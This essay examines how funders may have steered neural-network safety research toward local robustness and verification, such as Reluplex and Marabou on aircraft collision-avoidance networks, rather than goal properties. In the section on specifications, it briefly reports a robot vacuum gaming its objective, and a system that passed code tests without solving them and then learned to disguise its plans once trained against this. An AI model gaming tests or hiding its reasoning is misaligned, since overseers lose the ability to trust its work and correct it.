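# How funding shaped which safety properties machine learning researchers chose to study

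## The safety properties at issue and the ways money can influence a research topic

Research on neural network safety studies how programs that learn from data can fail, and how to show in advance that they will not. By the mid-2010s engineers were trying such programs in cars, aircraft and medical diagnosis. From about 2013 to 2022, most of the technical work on their safety was about whether a network's output stays correct when its input changes slightly. Far fewer researchers studied whether a system was pursuing the right goal. Defence agencies, aviation and car makers, national science councils, technology companies and philanthropies paid for the research, and some of them published detailed descriptions of what they wanted. It is harder to say whether they also chose its subject, because the more popular question was also much easier to state precisely.

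### Adversarial examples and local robustness

A trained neural network takes in numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and performs arithmetic on them in layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. In a classifier, each node in the last layer gives the score for one label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the answers fit a finite set of examples, but it doesn't guarantee what the network will do with other inputs.

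An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace the subject to a paper first posted in 2013 by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that even the most accurate networks had this weakness. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reproduce a case in which changing one pixel made a network read a green traffic light as red. Such errors can also occur without an adversary. In another case in the survey, two misspelt words in a medical record were enough to cause one.

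The corresponding safety property is local robustness: the network gives the same answer for every input within a fixed distance of one given input. Write N(x) for the label that network N gives to input x. Then N is locally robust at x, with distance δ, if

for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, N(x′) = N(x).

The max-norm distance ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image, every pixel value may change by up to δ at the same time.

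A toy network with two inputs shows how the check works. Label A's score is max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and label B's is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). At the point x = (0.6, 0.4), A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.5, so the label is A. Setting δ = 0.05 allows any point in a small square around x. Both scores stay positive throughout the square, so the ReLUs have no effect, and A's lead over B is x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5. The lead is smallest where x₁ is lowest and x₂ highest, at (0.55, 0.45). A still leads there by 0.65 to 0.50, so this one calculation proves that all of the infinitely many points in the square get label A. With δ = 0.15, the worst corner is (0.45, 0.55), where B leads by 0.50 to 0.35. If a person would still call that input an A, it is an adversarial example. The network is locally robust at x for any δ below 0.1.

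Neural network verification does this on a larger scale. It means proving by computation that a trained network has a stated property for all inputs in a region, or finding an input that breaks it. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them may have 2ⁿ separate cases. Within a small region around one point, many ReLUs stay on or stay off, as in the toy network, which leaves fewer cases to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, also tried a global version of robustness, which compares every pair of nearby inputs across a whole region and needs two copies of the network. Their program could check local robustness on networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness only on networks of a few dozen. *CAMUS* (2019), a paper on writing specifications for perception systems, says that all the work had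 gone into local robustness because global robustness was intractable. Any account that attributes the choice to funders has to address this explanation, which does not mention them.

### Properties that need a specification

Local robustness is one kind of input-output property, a statement that whenever the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. Cordeiro and colleagues write such a property as a precondition P and a postcondition Q: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds, where f is the function the network computes. For local robustness, P is "within δ of the given point" and Q is "has the same label as that point". For a network that advises pilots, P might be "another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching" and Q might be "the advice is not 'clear of conflict'".

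One algorithm can often check both properties, but they require different work beforehand. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software had to write the aircraft property from their knowledge of dangerous encounters, and it is useless for a network that reads X-rays. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, against which the system can be checked. Katz and colleagues describe obtaining one as a key challenge of verification, and they turned to robustness partly because it is desirable for every network. Specifying robustness requires only the network, a point and a distance.

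The saving is real but smaller than it looks. Huang and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example requires a human to agree that the changed input still deserves its old label. In practice, researchers often replace this judgment with an assumption that inputs a very small distance apart are the same. Someone must also choose the points and the value of δ, and a point near the border between two labels may need a much smaller δ than one far from it. A network can also be robust at a point but label it incorrectly, since the definition of robustness compares the network's answers only with one another.

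Goal and value properties concern what a system is trying to achieve, such as whether its objective matches what people want. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, use a textbook's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. It would do this even if its dirt-recognition network were locally robust at every image tested, so that a speck on the lens or a slight change in the light made no difference. The fault lies in the order, which should have been to keep the floor clean.

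Russell and colleagues give the form of a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The proof can be valid even if φ is false of the real world or ψ is something nobody would have wanted on reflection. Engineers therefore distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validation ("Did I build the right system?"). Nobody can prove that satisfying ψ leads to desirable behaviour, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to prove it against. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls this the specification problem: desired properties are often hard to specify in advance, and therefore hard to verify.

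Goals can still be studied mathematically. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, treats a machine's uncertainty about what a person wants as a formal game between the two. But the difficulty remains. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend, yet *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that in practice it mostly deals with behaviour, because scientists do not yet know what coherent goals, if any, current systems have. It also describes a system that found ways to pass tests of its code without solving the programming problems. When the developer trained it not to plan this, it learned to disguise its plans.

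### Five routes from money to topic

A funder can influence a research topic by choosing whom to pay, how to word its calls for proposals, how to score results, which test systems and data to supply, and what work to rule out.

The most obvious way to influence a research topic is to pay people to study it, and economists have measured this effect in other sciences. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside two to three million dollars for a narrow medical topic. He compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and closer to the topic of the competition, but both effects faded after four to five years. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%. Popp,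 Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, likewise found that scientists moved towards the subject of their grants. The shift was largest under ARPA-E, a US energy agency that sets out to attract newcomers, and smaller under the general calls of the National Science Foundation (NSF). Neither study covers machine learning researchers, who may need less money than biologists to change topic.

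A call for proposals sets out what research a funder will pay for and how it will judge proposals, so its wording influences what applicants write. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines calls that the US Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023. It finds that the calls often praise a method and then name one remaining obstacle, which becomes the research problem. In a 2020 call, the department praised machine learning but added that "minute perturbations" in operating conditions could easily defeat deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. An applicant who takes up that obstacle will work on small changes and has no particular reason to ask whether the objective was right. Even in calls for "basic" research, the department indicated that reviewers would rank proposals by their relevance to defence.

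A funder that asks for regular metrics can favour topics that are easy to measure without ever naming them. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing. The older ones remembered "patient money" from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which came without required deliverables. One dated its end to 2001, when a new director began to ask for metrics every year. Some interviewees regretted the loss of ideas that did not score well at once, including neural networks, while others thought that common measures had brought the field together. These are recollections about language research, but local robustness also suits yearly measurement very well, because a team can report the share of test points for which its proof succeeds, whereas nobody had a comparable figure for whether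 a system has the right goal.

Researchers also tend to concentrate on topics that have data or systems to test on. After the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English text, was released in 1993, "the climb started", as one of those interviewees put it. An example from verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. Katz and colleagues tried their program Reluplex on its prototype networks. An agency can influence a field in this way without giving grants to most of the people who use its system, so grant records may not show the effect at all.

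The bluntest way for funders to influence research is to exclude a topic or method. Widder and colleagues found several funding calls that forbade deep learning. The effect of a ban depends on whether researchers can get money elsewhere, as research on human embryonic stem cells showed. In *Governing Science*, a review of how policy shapes the content of research, Gläser and Laudel (2016) recount that the US government limited federal money to existing cell lines in 2001. American work declined until 2003, then recovered as elite universities used other money and scientists collaborated abroad. French law restricted all such research regardless of who funded it, so French scientists could not avoid the restrictions.

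### Researchers who persuade funders

Researchers also influence funders. Widder and colleagues call the relation "mutual enlistment" and observed that particular techniques appeared in defence funding calls shortly after becoming prominent among academics. Gläser and Laudel describe a cycle in which scientists promise results to win support, and the funder then turns the promises into requirements. In such cases, a call may closely match the papers that follow it even though researchers chose the subject.

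Research can also match a funder's priorities only superficially. Applicants describe existing plans in the funder's vocabulary, and some use part of one grant to start work on something else. Gläser and Laudel report a comparison in which Dutch scientists used national priority programmes to expand the chosen specialties, while Canadian scientists, who had less basic funding to fall back on, used similar programmes to continue their existing work. A change that follows new funding is also weak evidence that the funding caused it. One study attributed a rise in publications to a Spanish salary bonus introduced in 1989, but critics then showed that researchers outside the scheme had increased their output by a similar amount. The review concludes that little is known about how funding changes the content of research.

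### Four kinds of record

Calls for proposals are dated and state what a funder wanted in its own words, so they can show whether an agency asked for robustness before or after researchers began studying it. They do not show what the agency later funded. Widder and colleagues, who worked from 7,187 documents, describe calls as aspirational and suggest that studying the contracts would deepen their analysis.

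Grant databases give more direct evidence of funding, since they name recipients and usually amounts, but their descriptions date from the start of a project. For example, the Sloan Foundation's record of its grant for the energy study by Popp and his colleagues includes the question of whether established scientists would change direction, but the answer appears only in the later paper.

An acknowledgment is the note in a paper that names who paid for the work. Unlike a funding call or a grant record, it ties a funder to a finished result, but authors write these notes inconsistently. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) cites a count in which about 65% of articles by researchers in China named a funder, against fewer than 40% of those from Italy, India or Israel. The notes can also credit a funder that did not pay for the research. For *On the Reliability of Funding Acknowledgements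 as Research Data* (2022), Stahlman surveyed astronomers whose papers acknowledged NSF grants, and only 71.4% said that the NSF had funded the research in question. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* acknowledges partial military support for one author's work, but adds that the money was not specifically for that project. A simple count would still list the paper as funded by the Pentagon. In *Getting to the bottom of research funding* (2021), Aagaard, Mongeon and colleagues object to studies that examine one funder in isolation, since researchers may draw on several at once. *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) relies on acknowledgments and does not report how much each funder gave.

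Research agendas, in which researchers list the problems they think worth solving, are the best evidence of what the field knew about and could have chosen to study. The agenda by Russell and colleagues, first published in 2015, accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures and listed validity alongside verification, so ignorance of the goal problem cannot explain why so few people worked on it afterwards. An agenda does not prove that anyone did the work, and it may be partly a request for money. Russell and colleagues argue that even a modest chance of human-level AI would justify "a modest investment" in the research they recommend.

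## What acknowledgments say about who paid for robustness research

*Adversarial for Good* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined 91 papers on attacks against machine learning from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers thanked civilian government agencies more often than any other kind of funder. About a third of the papers had military funding, and slightly fewer had money from companies. Many had several funders, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with the choice of subject.

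### A count of 91 papers

The four authors mainly wanted to know why specialists in attacks on machine learning so rarely built tools that use attacks to protect people, for example by hiding their faces from recognition software. They suspected that the field's values were the reason. NeurIPS had just begun to require a "broader impact" statement in every submission, so they looked for those values in the statements and recorded each paper's funding on the same form.

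They began with all 1,918 papers that the conference accepted in 2020. A program kept the titles that contained "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" or "attack" and dropped those with "generative adversarial", the name of a technique in which two networks compete during training. They checked the remaining 154 papers by hand and kept the 91 that dealt with adversarial examples, corrupted training data, model theft, or defences against these. They excluded attacks on the privacy of training data.

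All four authors read the 16 papers the conference had chosen as spotlights and used them to settle the list of questions. Two of the four, assigned at random, then coded each of the other 75 papers. When the coders disagreed, they discussed the paper until they reached a consensus. Albert and colleagues do not report how often the coders disagreed. This omission matters little for the funding counts, because identifying a funder takes less interpretation than identifying an author's values.

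| Source of money | Papers | Share of the 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Government, non-military | 60 | 66% |
| Military | 32 | 35% |
| Industry | 28 | 31% |
| Non-profit or other | 9 | 10% |
| Academic fellowship | 7 | 8% |
| Not specified | 8 | 9% |
| No outside funding | 2 | 2% |

The rows add up to more than 91 because a paper can appear in several of them. If the eight papers with unspecified funding and the two with none appear in no other row, then 81 papers had at least one known funder. Those 81 account for 136 entries, or about 1.7 kinds of funder per paper. The civilian and military rows add up to 92, so at least 11 of the 81 papers had both kinds of government money. Forty-nine of the 81 had no military money.

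One of the 91 papers shows how the overlaps arise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) lists a different set of funders for each author. Florian Tramèr had funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and the NSF, and a gift from Open Philanthropy. Google supported Nicholas Carlini. Wieland Brendel had funding from the German research ministry and from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and Aleksander Mądry had two NSF awards. The paper also credits a DARPA contract without saying which author held it. These funders fit four rows of the table, and nothing in the note indicates that any of them asked for this study.

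### Robustness as an end in itself

Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. In 62 of these, Albert and colleagues found the assumption that machine learning systems ought to resist attack, whatever people use them for. They call this "robustness as a final value." Eleven statements did not make the assumption, and the coders could not tell in the other 15. One of the eleven pointed out that no technique for improving robustness works only on beneficial applications.

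This is weaker evidence about researchers' values than it appears. Fifty-eight of the 88 statements mostly repeated the paper's conclusions or its plans for future work. Researchers who have just built a defence will also probably say that defences are good if a conference asks them how their work might affect society. The study compared robustness with tools for resisting harmful systems, and did not examine whether the researchers had considered working on goal and value properties instead.

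Albert and colleagues suggest that funding can drive values and priorities, but they did not test whether it explains the 62 statements, and they did not publish a breakdown of the statements by funder. However, only 32 papers had military money, so at least 30 of the 62 statements must come from papers without it. Researchers therefore did not need defence funding to treat robustness as an end in itself.

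A real test would compare the statements of military-funded authors with those of other authors. Even a clear difference could mean either that the funding influenced what they wrote or that the agency picked researchers who already shared its outlook. The funding counts also need a comparison, because the study includes no such counts for the other 1,827 papers at the conference. If a third of those also had military funding, the same share among robustness papers would not be specific to robustness.

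Some of the 91 papers have little to do with neural network safety, such as one on estimating an average from unreliable data and two on "adversarial bandits", problems in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards an opponent may influence. They matched the title search because mathematicians use "robust" and "adversarial" in many senses.

### Funders named in founding papers

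The conference count covers a single year, when the field was already well established. The best evidence for the field's early years is in the acknowledgments of the papers that later researchers built on.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", names no funder. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were studying what the parts of an image-recognition network represent, and about half of the paper covers that. In the other half, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, and some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures. They presented these results as a puzzle about how networks generalise from their training data.

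Two years later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) treated the same weakness as a security problem in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They classified attackers by their aims and their knowledge of the network. They also built an attack that produced a chosen wrong label 97% of the time while altering about 4% of the input on average. One danger they described was a driverless car failing to stop because someone had slightly altered a stop sign. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work and employed one of the authors.

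Researchers soon needed a way to measure progress. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) objected that researchers were testing each defence with the same attack they had used to build it. They proposed measuring pointwise robustness, the distance from a point to the nearest input with a different label. For the toy network in the previous section, this distance is 0.1 at the point (0.6, 0.4). They then estimated the share of test images for which the distance fell below a fixed threshold. When they trained a digit-reading network against an older attack, the share estimated using that attack fell from 1.32% to 0.99%. The share estimated using their own method fell from 7.15% to 6.97%, so the network had hardly improved.

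The researchers who devised this figure named no funder. They gave a scientific reason for devising it, which was that nobody could compare defences without an independent measure. In this case at least, the demand for numbers came from inside the field, though such a figure also suits a funder who wants regular metrics.

Attacks and defences then developed in response to each other. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) broke a defence that had reduced an earlier attack's success rate to 0.5%, using new attacks that succeeded every time. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained networks on the most damaging changes they could find. One such network classified 87.3% of small colour photographs correctly when they were unaltered, and 45.8% under a strong attack that could shift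 each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) again addressed how to measure robustness.

Other researchers wanted proofs. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, exhaustively searched the region around an image for changes in its label. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked local robustness and other input-output properties on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Stanford University's project page, *Marabou*, lists the funders of Reluplex's successor, Marabou.

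The table lists funders under the names the researchers used. AFOSR is the US Air Force's office for basic research, and EPSRC is the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences.

| Work | Subject | Funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Existence of adversarial examples | None |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | Attacks that produce a chosen wrong label | Army Research Laboratory (Cyber Security CRA) |
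| Bastani and colleagues, 2016 | Distance to the nearest adversarial example | None |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | Stronger attacks for testing defences | Intel (ISTC for Secure Computing); Qualcomm; Cisco; AFOSR (MURI award); Hewlett Foundation (Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity) |
| Huang and colleagues, 2016 | Unchanged label throughout a region around an image | EPSRC (Programme Grant on Mobile Autonomy) |
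| Katz and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017 | Input-output properties, including local robustness | Intel |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Training for local robustness | NSF (two grants); Google Research Fellowship; Google PhD Fellowship; Sloan Research Fellowship |
| *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, 2019 | Measurement of robustness | German Federal Ministry of Education and Research; German Research Foundation; IARPA; Bosch Forschungsstiftung; Max Planck research school (IMPRS-IS); Centre for Integrative Neuroscience Tübingen |
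| Marabou, tool from 2019 (Stanford University) | Input-output properties, including local robustness | DARPA; Federal Aviation Administration; NSF; Israel Science Foundation; Binational Science Foundation; Ford; General Electric; Intel; Siemens; Semiconductor Research Corporation; Stanford CURIS program |

Companies, civilian science agencies, and military or intelligence agencies each appear in four of the nine rows. Nine well-known papers are too few for percentages, but they are evidence against the idea that one programme or one industry created the subject. Defence money arrived within two years of the discovery, but the acknowledgments do not show that it paid for the discovery itself.

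The conference count could not pick up four of the nine works in the table, including all three on verification, because their titles contain none of the words that Albert and colleagues searched for. Reluplex and Marabou were in any case presented at a separate conference for specialists in computer-aided verification. The 2020 figures therefore cover little of the work that aviation and car companies spent money on.

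### Marabou and its eleven funders

Like Reluplex, Marabou checks local robustness and other input-output properties. Its users write each property themselves, as inequalities between inputs and outputs.

Seven of the eleven funders are DARPA, the NSF, the Federal Aviation Administration, Ford, the chip maker Intel, and two makers of industrial equipment, Siemens and General Electric. The other four are the Israel Science Foundation, which supports academic science; the Binational Science Foundation, which pays for joint American and Israeli projects; the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a consortium of chip companies; and CURIS, a summer programme for Stanford students.

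No single funder on such a list can be credited with Marabou's direction. Marabou is a general tool, so each funder can use it to check its own network for the property it cares about. If DARPA had cared only about small changes to images, and the aviation regulator only about warnings to pilots, the researchers could have satisfied both with the same program and written the same acknowledgment.

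The funders may still have influenced the research. Their products differed, but they may well have all wanted a guarantee about how a component behaves. Such a guarantee is clearly useful to a company that buys or certifies components. Research on goal and value properties is less useful to it, at least while its networks do narrow jobs that engineers have already defined. Eleven funders with the same preference could narrow a field as much as one could, but their names alone do not show whether they shared that preference.

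*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) still thanked Ford, the NSF and the two foundations that support Israeli research, but did not mention DARPA, the Federal Aviation Administration, Intel, Siemens or General Electric. The new names included EPSRC, the European Research Council, China's national science foundation and two Stanford centres.

Researchers were also using Marabou for more than local robustness. One group looked for cases where a robot would keep returning to the same state forever. Another checked whether users of a program that schedules computing jobs could jump the queue by misstating what they needed. It proved that they could not in most of the cases it examined, but found some in which they could. This is still an input-output property, but it is closer to what people want from the system than a stable label is. Wu and colleagues describe a wider effort among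 verification researchers to go beyond adversarial robustness. We cannot tell from the two lists of funders whether new money encouraged the new uses or the tool spread to laboratories with other grants.

### What acknowledgments leave out

Salaries are the largest omission from acknowledgments. The 2013 paper had seven authors, of whom three worked at Google and a fourth gave both New York University and Facebook as his employers. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* had six, three of them at Microsoft Research. Anyone counting acknowledgments would record both papers as having no known funder, although companies were paying several of the people who wrote them. But Tramèr and colleagues stated that Google supported Carlini's research, so the same arrangement can count as industry funding in one paper and not in another. If Albert and colleagues went by the acknowledgments,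 their figure of 28 papers with industry money is probably too low.

The notes in the table do not give amounts either. Marabou's list gives a student programme as much space as a DARPA contract. Some help was not financial. Mądry et al., for example, thanked a colleague for the use of his computers.

The legal form of an award gives a rough idea of how much say the funder had. In the United States, an agency uses a cooperative agreement when it expects to be substantially involved in the work, and a grant when it does not. The Army Research Laboratory supported Papernot and colleagues through a cooperative agreement, and one of its own scientists was an author. This is better evidence of involvement than the NSF's appearance in a list of grants. Open Philanthropy's gift to Tramèr probably came with fewer conditions than the DARPA contract in the same note. Still, an agency can take part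 in research without choosing the topic, and both the Army and IARPA notes include the standard disclaimer that the conclusions are the authors' own.

Researchers often list money that a funder awarded for something else. The British grant that funded *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* was for mobile autonomy, a much broader subject. Two of the funding sources for *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* were neuroscience programmes. Fellowships such as those from Google and the Sloan Foundation support a person, who can work on several topics.

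US defence agencies and the NSF include the year in their award numbers, which sometimes shows that the money came before the topic. The Air Force award that Carlini and Wagner listed dates from 2012, and one of the NSF grants in the paper by Mądry and colleagues dates from 2011. Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep networks only in 2013, so neither funder can have had that discovery in mind. The Air Force may have been interested in attacks on machine learning more generally, which security researchers had been studying since at least 2006. But researchers who spent an older, broader grant on adversarial examples largely chose that topic themselves.

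Acknowledgments don't record rejected proposals. Those in robustness papers would look as they do now if a science agency had turned down every application to study whether AI systems pursue the right goals, and also if nobody had applied. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the agency's files on unsuccessful applicants, or at least a matching count of who paid for papers on goals in the same years. Neither the table nor the study of NeurIPS papers includes such a count.

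## How aircraft collision avoidance became the standard test of verification

Aviation engineers needed guarantees about neural networks well before anyone found adversarial examples in them. In the 1990s and 2000s, NASA flew neural networks in the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter to see whether they could help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. Such software was hard to certify. DO-178B, the standard that regulators then applied to aircraft software, required developers to write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test it against them. But most of what a trained network does depends on its weights, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Networks that kept learning in flight were even harder to certify, because they could change after testing.

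Certification was about whether the software did its job, a broader question than whether a small change in its input would disrupt it. The broader question also applied to the aircraft collision avoidance system that later became the standard test for verification programs.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Regulators require large commercial aircraft to carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are left or right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). In the original design, the software looks up the situation in a table that holds a score for each advisory. The developers had a computer calculate these scores for a huge number of situations, to avoid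 collisions without raising too many needless alerts.

The system passed a flight test on a NASA drone in 2014, but the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers made the table 180 times smaller by removing entries in regions where the scores varied smoothly. The smaller table still covered about 120 million situations and took up over 2 gigabytes, and the developers worried that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it.

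In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. The best and second-best advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can change the advice. With ordinary training, the network gave the same turning advice as the table only 72–74% of the time. Agreement rose to 90–94% when the researchers put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking. The network performed better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the researchers still warned of "significant certification concerns" about using a network at all.

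Engineers then replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones to make each lookup faster. Seven quantities describe each situation. The engineers limited two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, to five and nine values respectively, and trained one network for each of the 5 × 9 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in all, and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The 45 networks together take up less than 3 MB.

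These networks were unusually convenient for verification. Each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can turn "the intruder is close and approaching from the left" into a few inequalities. Nobody knows how to write "a pedestrian is crossing the road" as inequalities between pixels. The engineers also had the original table, which gave them an independent idea of the right advice.

### How Reluplex works

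Simulating a finite number of encounters cannot cover the infinitely many values that a network's inputs can take. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to cover them all, basing it on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample. Suppose a user wants to prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. The user gives the ranges of inputs that describe such an encounter and adds the condition that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which means the network advises it. Reluplex then searches for an input that meets these conditions. If there is none, the property holds.

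1. The program represents each ReLU by two variables, the total that the node receives and the value that it passes on. The network's weighted sums become linear equations, and the ranges in the question become upper and lower bounds.
2. It sets every variable to zero and looks for variables outside their bounds. It moves one of them back inside, then adjusts others so that the equations still hold. In the simplex method, this involves repeatedly exchanging which variables the program sets directly and which it calculates from the rest, a step called a pivot.
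3. When all the bounds hold, it checks the ReLUs. Until now it has allowed a node to pass on a value that doesn't match its total. It repairs a mismatch by changing one of the two variables. The repair may push something else out of bounds, which sends the program back to step 2.
4. If everything fits, the program has found a counterexample. If a variable is out of bounds and no adjustment can bring it back, no counterexample exists in the case under examination.
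5. If the program has had to work on the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two. It assumes that the ReLU is on in one case and off in the other, and searches both.

The property is proved only when every case has been ruled out. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Splitting on every ReLU at the start would be simplest, but 300 ReLUs give 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check. Reluplex avoids most splits by postponing them. It also tightens the bounds as it goes. If the equations imply that a node's total is always positive, for example, its ReLU must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the tighter bounds to settle the rest.

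"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two of the solvers solved none, and two solved two each. The commercial program Gurobi quickly solved three but ran out of time on the five that required it to split the problem into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

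### A network small enough to check by hand

The paper's example has one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y. One node receives p = x and passes on P = max(0, p). The other receives q = −x and passes on Q = max(0, q). The output is y = P + Q. The task is to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

| Step | x | p | P | q | Q | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
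| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not P + Q |
| Raise P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | P is not max(0, p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q is not −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is yes, for instance at x = 0.5. After the third line, the first ReLU was wrong because its total was 0 but it passed on 0.5. The program repaired it by raising p and never had to split. The program also records a broken equation in an extra variable that has to return to zero, but the table leaves these variables out.

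Proving that something can't happen takes more work. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, and the question is whether y can reach 1.2. Neither P nor Q can exceed 1, but these bounds alone would allow y to be as high as 2, so repairs will not settle the question and the program has to split the problem into cases. If the first ReLU is on, x is at least 0. Then q is at most 0, so Q is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If the first ReLU is off, x is at most 0. Then P is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. So y can't reach 1.2 in either case. Two ReLUs could have required four cases, but two were enough here because the state of one ReLU determined the state of the other.

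The aircraft networks showed the same reduction on a larger scale. Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the ‘black box’ of machine learning systems*, a 2017 article for the public, reports a reduction from 2³⁰⁰ possibilities to about a million. Reluplex made between about 24,000 and 1.5 million splits for the properties it could settle.

### Ten properties of the aircraft's task

The main experiment tested ten properties that described what the collision-avoidance system should do. Some applied to nearly all of the 45 networks and others to only one.

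| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 7.8 |
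| 4. A second situation with the intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Failed | 11 |
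| 9. Consistent advice in another region of inputs | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Consistent advice in another region of inputs | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

Of the 171 combinations of property and network, 130 held, 36 failed and five timed out. The work took about ten days of computing, not counting the timeouts.

Not all of these properties are about avoiding a crash. Property 6, for example, rules out unnecessary turns. Lindsey Kuper, a researcher at Intel, explains in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) that needless warnings are wasteful and can lead pilots to ignore them.

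The two properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Property 2 failed for 35 networks, but the researchers judged the networks' behavior acceptable and the specification stricter than the task required. The networks strongly tended to repeat the previous advisory, so if the last advice had been to turn, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even when the intruder was far away. Even for a narrow task, with experts available and a table to compare against, one of the ten properties did not describe what the researchers wanted. Properties about goals and values are also hard to specify correctly, and researchers have no such table to check them against.

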